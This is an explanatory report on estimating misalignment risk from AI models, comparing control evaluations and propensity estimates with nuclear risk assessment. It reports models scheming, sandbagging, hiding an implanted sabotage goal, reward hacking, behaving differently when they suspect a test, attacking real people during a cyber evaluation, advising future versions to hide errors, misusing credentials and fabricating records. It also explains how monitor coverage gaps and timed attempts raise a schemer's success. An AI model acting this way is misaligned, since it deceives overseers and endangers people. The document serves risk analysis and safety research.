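# Control evaluations that assume misalignment as a substitute for propensity estimates

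## Misalignment risk as attempt and success

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating how often a complex system will fail and how much damage the failures will do. An analyst identifies the sequences of events that could end in an accident, assigns each a probability and a consequence, and combines them into an estimate of risk. Nuclear regulators rely on the method, and engineering societies publish standards for what an acceptable assessment must contain. A comparable standard for AI models would require an estimate of the probability that the model itself will try to cause harm, and there is no agreed way to produce one.

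Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but a count of a capable AI model's misdeeds in a test may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, because the model might recognise the test and behave well. Some safety researchers instead assume that the model is trying to cause harm and measure how often the safeguards around it prevent that harm. A standard-setter then has to decide whether this measurement can replace an estimate of how often the model would try to cause harm.

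### Misalignment, scheming and propensity

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of RobotCorp, a fictional company that builds robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. Suppose the agent writes the routine that slows a robot's arm when somebody comes near. The agent may misread the specification and get the routine wrong. This is an unintentional error, which ordinary software testing is meant to catch.

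Misalignment is a disposition to act against what a model's developers and users intend. For example, a misaligned agent might switch off a safety check that keeps rejecting its work, without hiding the change. Scheming is the covert, strategic form of misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal its developers did not intend, hides that goal, and behaves well when it thinks somebody is checking. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), the goal can be anything that gives the model a reason to conceal it and plan around oversight. Earlier writers mostly used such terms for a strategy that a model adopts during training, but Balesni and colleagues also include scheming that first arises in use. This matters to RobotCorp because an agent could be harmless when it leaves its developer and start scheming because of what it reads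 on the job.

Propensity is the probability that a model attempts a harmful action in a stated range of situations. The range must be stated because the same model may have a different propensity when it can release code to customers than when it can only suggest code, since the opportunities for harm differ. Conditional risk is the probability of harm given that the model is misaligned and attempts it. RobotCorp can learn something about conditional risk by testing its own review process, but it is poorly placed to learn much about propensity because the model's developer holds most of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that a customer in this position would benefit from a safety argument for the model that it could build into its own safety argument, but that developers do not currently provide one.

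### The risk equation

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, take over from established safety practice. For a system that might cause harm on purpose, the probability splits in two:

Risk = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × size of the harm

or, in symbols, R = P(A) × P(S | A) × H, where the upright bar means "given". P(A) is the propensity and P(S | A) is the conditional risk.

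Some invented figures show how strongly risk depends on the first factor, the chance of an attempt. Suppose RobotCorp's safeguards miss 2 in every 100 attempts to ship a dangerous fault, and a shipped fault costs $10 million. The expected loss per attempt is then $200,000. The expected annual loss is $20 if the chance of an attempt in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and $20,000 if the chance is 1 in 10. Even if RobotCorp knew exactly how well its safeguards work, it could still be unsure of its risk by a factor of a thousand.

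Both probabilities need a stated time period. The figures above are for one attempt a year. An agent that made 100 independent attempts, each with a 2 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time. In practice, a failed attempt may get the agent caught and withdrawn, which would prevent later attempts. Balesni and colleagues expect this in most cases, but note that under some arrangements failed attempts could go unnoticed for a long time.

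The two probabilities are also linked. A scheming model might hold back when it judges the risk of being caught too high, so stronger safeguards can lower P(attempt) as well as P(success given attempt). But a model that waits for its best chance will succeed more often when it does try than its average chance of success across all opportunities would suggest.

The severity of the harm is also hard to quantify. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the worst outcome is human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so any probability above zero makes the risk infinite. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets them stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

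Other researchers cut the probability more finely. Balesni and colleagues divide the chance of an attempt into two parts, so that the probability of an unacceptable outcome from scheming becomes

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme given can) × P(unacceptable outcome given will scheme).

They use the formula to organise an argument, and they warn that numbers put into it would very likely be miscalibrated. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology and also has three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to keep going despite monitoring. The motive corresponds mainly to P(attempt), and the other two to P(success given attempt). In both versions, P(attempt) is the hard number to estimate.

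### What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation estimates P(success given attempt) by experiment. The evaluators assume that the model is trying to cause harm. A red team of people, models or both plays the misaligned model and tries to cause a harmful outcome that the evaluators have defined beforehand. The safeguards operate as they would in real use. The evaluators then measure how often the red team succeeded and how much useful work the system still completed. They need the second measurement because a company can always prevent harm by blocking everything the agent does.

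Balesni and colleagues propose a contest to decide which tests to run. A blue team explains why its safeguards should hold. A red team names a failure it thinks it could still cause and proposes a way to check. A judge rules on whether the failure would be serious and whether the check is fair. If the safeguards are too weak, the blue team must change them before the next round. The contest ends when the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept, though the red team can reopen it after deployment. Nobody had tried the scheme extensively when Balesni and colleagues proposed it.

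If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the success rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That figure is specific to the red team, safeguards and setting tested. It applies to the real model only if the red team is at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model would be, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that. The evaluation also doesn't measure whether the model would ever make an attempt, so an aligned coding agent and a misaligned one of equal skill would get the same result.

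### Inability, control and alignment arguments

Control evaluations are one source of evidence among several. A developer who wants to show that the risk is low can argue that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try. Balesni and colleagues set out arguments of all these kinds, and they divide the first into two:

| Argument | Claim | Factor it lowers | Main evidence |
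|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The model cannot devise and carry out a covert strategy | P(attempt) | Capability tests |
| Harm inability | The model could not cause the harm even without safeguards | P(success given attempt) | Capability tests |
| Harm control | Safeguards would prevent the harm | P(success given attempt) | Control evaluations |
| Alignment | The model would not try | P(attempt) | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave; study of how training produces scheming |

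In 2024, developers relied mainly on the inability argument. It can depend on the setting, since a model with superhuman powers of persuasion cannot use them if its only job is to sort documents into categories. But the argument weakens as models improve, and its first version was already becoming hard to defend when Balesni and colleagues wrote. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, a short summary of their work, reports that some public systems, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, could do basic scheming, though a person reading the model's output could follow it.

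Inability arguments also depend on propensity, because a capability test shows what a model cannot do only if the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", would look safe even if it had the dangerous capability. A developer therefore has to show separately that the model is not sandbagging, for instance by monitoring it during the test or by first training it on examples of good performance.

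Alignment arguments directly address the missing estimate of how likely a model is to attempt harm, but Balesni and colleagues give them only a supporting role. They found little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether anyone could. Developers therefore have to rely increasingly on harm control, because if a model is clearly able to cause harm and its developer cannot show that it would not try to, the developer can only point to the safeguards.

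### An objection from safety engineering

Balesni and colleagues call the finished product a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from older industries, and the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the name without the full engineering practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they decommission the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs once a model exists, to argue that it is safe to release. On the older view, an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

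Their complaint is logical at its core, because AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the record of such cases in dangerous industries. That record comes from the whole practice, so it doesn't support a version that leaves out most of the practice.

This criticism applies directly to control evaluations, which test a finished model behind a given set of safeguards and yield no evidence about the choices made in training it. It is a little unfair to Balesni and colleagues, who want their arguments to cover training and internal use as well as public release, though Feakins and colleagues do acknowledge that some of the AI literature alludes to these other stages. One group of AI researchers has suggested turning good safety-case arguments into fixed rules, and Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should change with the system it describes. They also call for industry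 standards on individual AI hazards, so they seem to object only to rigid standards.

### What a PRA standard does

Nuclear PRA standards avoid some of that rigidity because they specify what an assessment must include but leave the choice of method to the analyst. The main American standard comes from two professional societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses such standards with exceptions of its own, and *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) explains how NRC staff use them. Following the standard is one acceptable route to approval, and a plant operator may propose another.

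The standard has requirements for each part of the risk model, such as the list of events that can start an accident or the treatment of human error. A high-level requirement states the part's general objective, and supporting requirements set the minimum an analyst must do to meet it.

A capability category is a grade of detail and realism for part of a risk model, and is unrelated to AI capabilities. NRC distinguishes the grades by the scope and detail of the analysis, how much of the data is specific to the plant, and how realistically the model reflects the plant's expected response. Category I is the minimum. Category II is current good practice, and NRC staff expect it to be enough for most purposes. Parts of one assessment may reach different grades, and the grade each part needs depends on the decision being made. For example, current good practice leaves pipe failures out of the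 model, but an operator who wants to change pipe inspections must include them.

The two societies dropped Category III in 2022. The foreword to ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explains that Category II already calls for refined, realistic analysis of whatever matters most to the risk, and that a standard should codify only the minimum.

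The standard also requires peer review by qualified people who did not work on the assessment. They check it against the requirements and record its strengths and weaknesses. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains that the regulator's staff then do not have to go through the whole model and can concentrate on its key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. In an AI risk model, the value the developer chose for P(attempt) would be an obvious assumption to examine.

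The calculation of earthquake risk at nuclear plants has nearly the same structure as the equation for AI. One analysis estimates how often shaking of each strength will strike the site. A second, the fragility analysis, estimates the probability that equipment fails given shaking of that strength. A control evaluation resembles the fragility analysis. Engineers also use a shortcut called the seismic margins method, which focuses on how much shaking a plant can withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept this method for the seismic part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because it does not define and quantify the accident sequences that an earthquake would set off. Separate guidance does let applicants for new reactor licences use a version built on a PRA.

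A scheming model is more like a deliberate attacker than an earthquake. Geologists can study the record of past earthquakes, and the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on when defenses are weak. The ASME/ANS standard has no requirements to copy for deliberate attacks, because sabotage and terrorism are the only hazards it explicitly excludes.

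## How far a model's propensity can be measured

Researchers use the word "propensity" for at least three quantities, and good evidence about one can be worthless for another.

### Test rates, deployment rates and hidden goals

The test rate is the share of trials in a test set in which a model takes a harmful action. The deployment rate is the same share in real use. The hidden-goal probability is the chance that the model has a goal its developers did not intend and would act on it only when it matters, for instance when it could do great damage unobserved. Test and deployment rates are frequencies, so an evaluator can measure them by counting harmful actions. A single model either has a hidden goal or doesn't, so the hidden-goal probability expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about that model.

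Suppose RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, gives two coding agents 3,000 test tasks each, and neither does anything harmful. One agent has no hidden goal. The other would plant a fault in the robots' software if it could send an update to every customer at once, but none of the tasks offers that chance. The two may also behave identically in real use until somebody lets them release updates. RobotCorp would get the same results from either agent, so the results are no evidence of whether an agent has the hidden goal.

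OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. The researchers counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that mattered to the task. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller model, fell from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent. *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, a news report on the same work in The Decoder, adds that the researchers implanted a hidden goal in a model, to sabotage a hypothetical "GPT-5". Further alignment training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back, which showed that the goal had survived even though the model's visible conduct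 had improved.

### What a clean record rules out

A clean record does put a limit on the test rate. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator finds the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean trials, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

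An agent that never misbehaves in 3,000 trials could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day if it handles a million tasks a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion users run agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could produce many failures. Ruling out a rate that low through repeated testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

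The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If RobotCorp's 3,000 trials were 100 rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the rewording made no difference to the agent, RobotCorp would in effect have 30 trials and a limit of about 10 percent. The rule assumes too that the grader catches every bad action. A grader that misses half of them doubles the limit for 3,000 independent trials from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, faced this problem when it built a monitor to spot models cheating in its tests. AISI refined the monitor several times and checked it against cases that staff had identified by hand, but it still tells readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

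For scheming, the most important assumption is that the tested situations resemble the ones the limit is supposed to cover. Suppose RobotCorp draws its 3,000 tasks at random from the agent's real work, and one task in 10,000 offers an opportunity to do serious harm. The sample has a 74 percent chance of containing no such task, in which case an agent that would take every such opportunity would pass the test. The 0.1 percent limit would still be correct, since the agent's true rate is only 0.01 percent, but the agent would attempt serious harm about 100 times over a million tasks. RobotCorp could test the dangerous situations separately, but it would have to construct them, and a model can more easily recognise a constructed situation as a test.

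### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, improve on brute-force testing by predicting rare behaviours from a small sample of queries. Some queries are much more likely than others to set off a bad response, and the paper calls this likelihood a query's elicitation probability. The largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the size of the sample, so an evaluator can measure the trend on a small sample and extend it. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries, and covered behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions.

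A second approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, and sample responses from that version. They weight each harmful response by

P(response from the original model) / P(response from the unsafe version).

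If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give some harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an event. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. At that probability, about 95 percent of 500-sample batches drawn from the original model would contain no harmful response.

The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes how an unsafe version may produce many harmful responses but rarely the ones the original is most likely to give. When one of those does appear, it gets an enormous weight, and the estimate swings wildly or collapses. This problem seems likely to arise with a hidden goal, because an evaluator who doesn't know the goal has no obvious way to build an unsafe version that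 shares it.

OpenAI has tried to estimate the rate of misbehaviour in deployment by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

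The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became substantially more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an older test built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly. This comparison covers only disallowed content, because the older test has no equivalent for other misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed.

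The method badly underestimated one behavior, "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit without doing the task as intended). The researchers expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that a perfect simulation would have cut the worst error to about 2.5-fold.

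RobotCorp's risk estimate was uncertain by a factor of a thousand because the chance of an attempt was unknown, so an estimate of that chance accurate to within a factor of five, or even 21, would be a great improvement if it covered the right behaviour. But this one covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The main study left out business accounts, OpenAI's own staff and its coding tool Codex, which are closer to the settings where an agent like RobotCorp's would work. The researchers also predicted in advance that no new kind of misalignment would appear, but the prediction applied only to behaviour in at least 0.003 percent of traffic, or 30 conversations in a million. A model that misbehaved only when it had a one-in-a-million opportunity would stay well below that threshold.

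### Updating on a clean result

None of these methods estimates the hidden-goal probability. An evaluator who looks for a hidden goal and finds none should still lower that probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Write π for the probability before the test, known as the prior, and d for the detection rate, meaning the chance that the test exposes a model that does have a hidden goal. If the test never raises a false alarm, then

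P(hidden goal given a clean test) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned in this way. A test with a detection rate of 60 percent exposes 60 of them. The other 40 pass along with the 900 aligned models, so 4.3 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. With a detection rate of 95 percent, only 5 misaligned models pass, and the share is 0.55 percent. The prior matters as much as the test does:

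| Prior | After a clean test that detects 60% | After a clean test that detects 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 29% | 4.8% |

To lower a prior of 10 percent to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need a test that exposes 99.9 percent of misaligned models.

Running more tests may not help much. Five independent tests that each detect 60 percent of misaligned models would together miss only about 1 percent of them. But if the 40 misaligned models that passed the first test did so because they can detect testing, they will probably pass the other four too, and the share of passing models that are misaligned stays at 4.3 percent.

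The detection rate is unknown because evaluators have no collection of naturally misaligned models on which to try their tests. They build substitutes instead, like the model with the implanted sabotage goal. A result on a substitute applies to a natural schemer only if the schemer would be no better at hiding. The implanted goal resurfaced because researchers searched for it with adversarial prompts, so the detection rate also depends on how hard and how cleverly evaluators search.

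The prior is also a matter of judgement, and developers have expressed theirs in words that can't be converted into a value of π. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming. A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

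### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is the main reason to doubt that detection rates are high. It can develop without developers deliberately training for it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their capabilities training went on, in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

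A model can look better than it is when it suspects it is being tested. In the study of covert actions, models often speculated that they were in a test. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at noticing tests.

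The bias can also run the other way, with models behaving worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones. What they thought the test was for also made a large difference. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8 percent of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response.

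Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Still, their result means an evaluator cannot correct for awareness just by adding a safety margin, because the direction of the error depends on what the model believes. The test remained somewhat useful for ranking models. OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment* that models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use.

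Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report AISI's latest results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that let monitors catch frontier models misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

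The 96 percent figure doesn't show that suspecting a test made Mythos 5.2 behave any better. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it might have acted the same way if it had never considered the question.

But the figure doesn't rule out the suspicious reading either. The obvious check is to look only at runs in which the model wrote nothing about being tested. If the model mentioned a test in 96 percent of 1,000 runs, 40 would remain. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, the evaluator could only put its rate of bad behaviour in runs of this kind below about 7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 runs of perfect behaviour. The model might also have recognised the test in some of the 40 without writing that down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may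 recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to have stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, though not strong enough to overturn the company's safety argument.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence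 of misalignment even when the model believes that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that convinces itself of this in a test could do the same in deployment. A failed test should therefore raise the estimate of propensity by more than a passed test lowers it.

### Evidence from training and real use

Apollo Research expects tests of the final version of a model to be insufficient for assessing scheming, so it argues for looking at training for other evidence about propensity. It wants outside experts to carry out "training-run assessments", in which they would examine intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, the data, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

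Training records and early versions of a model can provide evidence about hidden goals that a test score cannot. An early version may be too clumsy to conceal a goal that the final version conceals well. If a training task rewards a model for deceiving its grader, an expert can see that in the task, however well the finished model behaves. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

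The specialists will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on later models, and they have four questions to answer:

- Does training create incentives for such behaviour?
- Can tests bring it out?
- Does it emerge when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Can anyone detect the reasoning that goes with it?

Findings about incentives would inform the prior in the Bayesian calculation. Findings about tests and detectable reasoning would inform the detection rate, and the record of internal use would help estimate a deployment rate for one important setting.

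OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In another case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. This looks more like a misreading than scheming, but a count of real behaviour would include such events, which a test designer may never think of.

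OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. These auditors change a model's tasks and surroundings, then try again based on its response. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Because the auditors choose situations to provoke failures, their results cannot show how often a model misbehaves in deployment. But the auditors can raise the detection rate, which matters most in the hidden-goal calculation.

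The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects reports of scheming-related behaviour by deployed models. SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents* reproduces its summary of the first five months. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold, so extra attention probably doesn't account for the whole increase. None of the incidents was catastrophic. However, the centre's count isn't adjusted for how much agents were used. If people gave them five times as many tasks over those months, the rate of incidents per task may not have changed.

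Developers can act on such evidence. OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A standard for AI risk models would require more, because independent reviewers would have to be able to check the estimate. The terms of the Apollo pilot show how hard this could be. OpenAI will provide code, training data, results of training runs and access to intermediate versions of its models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes, so a peer reviewer might receive a propensity estimate without the data needed to check it.

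## The argument for setting propensity to one

A developer who cannot defend an estimate of propensity can still calculate the risk by setting propensity to one. This cannot be an underestimate, because no probability exceeds one. The result then depends on the conditional risk, which control evaluations are designed to measure.

### The bound

Let M stand for "the model is misaligned" and H for "serious harm occurs during the deployment". The model is either misaligned or not, so

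P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + P(not M) × P(H | not M).

P(M) and P(not M) add up to one, which makes P(H) a weighted average of the two conditional terms. An average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it, so

P(H) ≤ the larger of P(H | M) and P(H | not M).

Assuming misalignment gives an upper bound on risk that doesn't depend on P(M), the probability that the agent is misaligned. Suppose a misaligned coding agent at RobotCorp would cause a serious accident with a probability of 2 percent, and an agent that isn't misaligned would do so with a probability of 0.1 percent. The total risk is 0.29 percent if P(M) is 10 percent, and 1.05 percent if P(M) is 50 percent. It can't exceed 2 percent for any value of P(M), so RobotCorp can use 2 percent without estimating P(M).

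Setting P(M) to one removes the second term, which covers harm from a model that isn't misaligned. This is safe only if harm is less likely without misalignment than with it. If an aligned model had a 3 percent chance of causing an accident through honest mistakes, and a misaligned model had a 2 percent chance of causing harm, the resulting estimate of 2 percent would be too low for every value of P(M) below one. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped develop control evaluations, drops this term in one calculation. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that a model is scheming by a 10 percent chance that a scheming model escapes its developer's control, and gets 2.5 percent. The essay acknowledges that this ignores escapes by models that are misaligned but not scheming. An analyst doing a PRA could avoid the problem by estimating accidental harm separately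 and adding it.

Setting propensity to one combines two worst-case assumptions, that the model is misaligned and that it will attempt the harm. The red team in a control evaluation always makes the attempt, but a misaligned model might never find an opportunity it thought worth the risk.

### What the bound needs from the evaluation

The inequality itself is just arithmetic. To use it with a measured number, a developer has to accept four premises:

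- The red team does at least as well against the safeguards as the real model would.
- The safeguards in the test match the safeguards in use.
- A result per attempt can be converted into a result for the whole deployment.
- Models that are not misaligned are no more dangerous than models that are.

Whether the red team is strong enough depends on which model it represents, and the danger from other models depends on how broadly the developer defines misalignment. Whether the safeguards match, and how attempts convert to deployments, depend more on how the developer runs the system.

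### Whether the tested safeguards are the ones in use

Safeguards that a company believes are running may be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The lapse shows that a safeguard can be missing from a large amount of traffic for eleven months, even at a company that takes the danger seriously. It doesn't contradict any control evaluation, because these filters guard against misuse by people.

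Partial coverage is more common than a complete lapse. In a risk report that rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. A small gap in coverage can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. Suppose RobotCorp's safeguards cover 99 percent of its agent's tasks, and an attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time on those tasks and every time on the rest. An agent that chose its moments at random would succeed in about 2 percent of attempts, twice the tested rate. An agent that could tell which tasks were uncovered would succeed every time. Engineers can treat a pump that is out of service 1 percent of the time as a small addition to risk because the timing of accidents doesn't depend on whether the pump is working.

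Safeguards can also weaken after the test. Balesni and colleagues list several ways this can happen, including that human reviewers grow less vigilant after long periods without an incident, the environment changes, and anyone who steals the model can run it without safeguards. Ordinary product decisions can have the same effect. If RobotCorp tested an agent that began each task with no memory of earlier ones, and later let it keep notes between tasks to make it more useful, the test result would describe a system that RobotCorp no longer runs.

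Even with the same safeguards, the tasks and surroundings affect the result. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) found that using safety measured in one test setting to estimate safety in another gave an error of 10.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points when the second setting's own tasks were simulated. An error of either size would exceed RobotCorp's 2 percent. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* (Soto, 2025) lists designing test environments that closely mimic deployment among the main challenges.

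A standard could partly address this by limiting each result to stated conditions. The developer would list the safeguards that must be running, the share of traffic they must cover, and the changes that require a new test. Reviewers could check most of that list against records.

### From one attempt to a whole deployment

Risk limits usually cover a period of use. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives the example of keeping the probability of data theft below 0.1 percent over a deployment's lifetime. If a control evaluation counts successes per attempt, comparing its result with such a limit requires converting one figure into the other.

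By the 3/n rule, 300 clean red-team trials put the success rate below about 1 percent per attempt. If RobotCorp's deployed agent makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 1 percent and the company does nothing about the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

A clean result in the test is thus compatible with harm being more likely than not.

But a developer who catches a model attempting serious harm would probably do something about it. Redwood Research's *Win/continue/lose scenarios and execute/replace/audit protocols* separates three ways in which an attempt can end. The model succeeds, the developer catches it, or the attempt fails without anyone noticing and the deployment carries on. Write s for the probability of success and c for the probability of a catch, and assume that the first catch ends the deployment. If the model keeps trying until it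 succeeds or gets caught, the chance V that it eventually succeeds satisfies

V = s + (1 − s − c) × V,

because an attempt that fails unnoticed leaves the model where it started. Solving for V gives

V = s / (s + c).

If an attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 50 percent chance of being caught, V is 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. In Redwood Research's example, the chances are 10 percent and 20 percent, so the model has a one in three chance of succeeding before it is caught.

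The catch rate makes an enormous difference. The success rate is 1 percent per attempt in every row of this table:

| Chance of a catch per attempt | Chance of harm within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An evaluator who reported only the success rate would give all five systems the same score. The report also has to separate detected failures from undetected ones, since only detected failures end the deployment.

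The formula for V does not contain the number of attempts, which depends on the model's propensity. A developer who commits to stopping at the first catch can therefore say that the risk is at most 2 percent however many times the model would try. Without that commitment, the developer needs an upper limit on the number of attempts, which requires estimating the model's behaviour.

Watching the early part of a deployment gives some information about that number. Redwood Research considers a model that makes 1,000 attempts and cannot tell early use from late use. If the developer carefully reviews the first 0.25 percent of the model's work, the reviewed part has a 92 percent chance of containing an attempt, though the reviewers might still miss it. But for a model that makes 100 attempts, which were enough to produce the 63 percent risk, the chance is only 22 percent. The model may also face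 different situations later.

The formula also treats all attempts alike, so the red team must be as free to wait for its best opportunity as a real schemer would be.

### What happens after a catch

Redwood Research's account of the conversion starts from safeguards that catch 99 percent of attempts. If nothing changes after a catch, a model that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer learns enough from each catch to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance is about 2 percent. If the developer stops at the first catch, it is 1 percent. The safeguards and the test result are the same in all three cases.

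Halving is an illustrative assumption. If each catch reduced the chance of success by only a tenth, the total would be about 9.5 percent.

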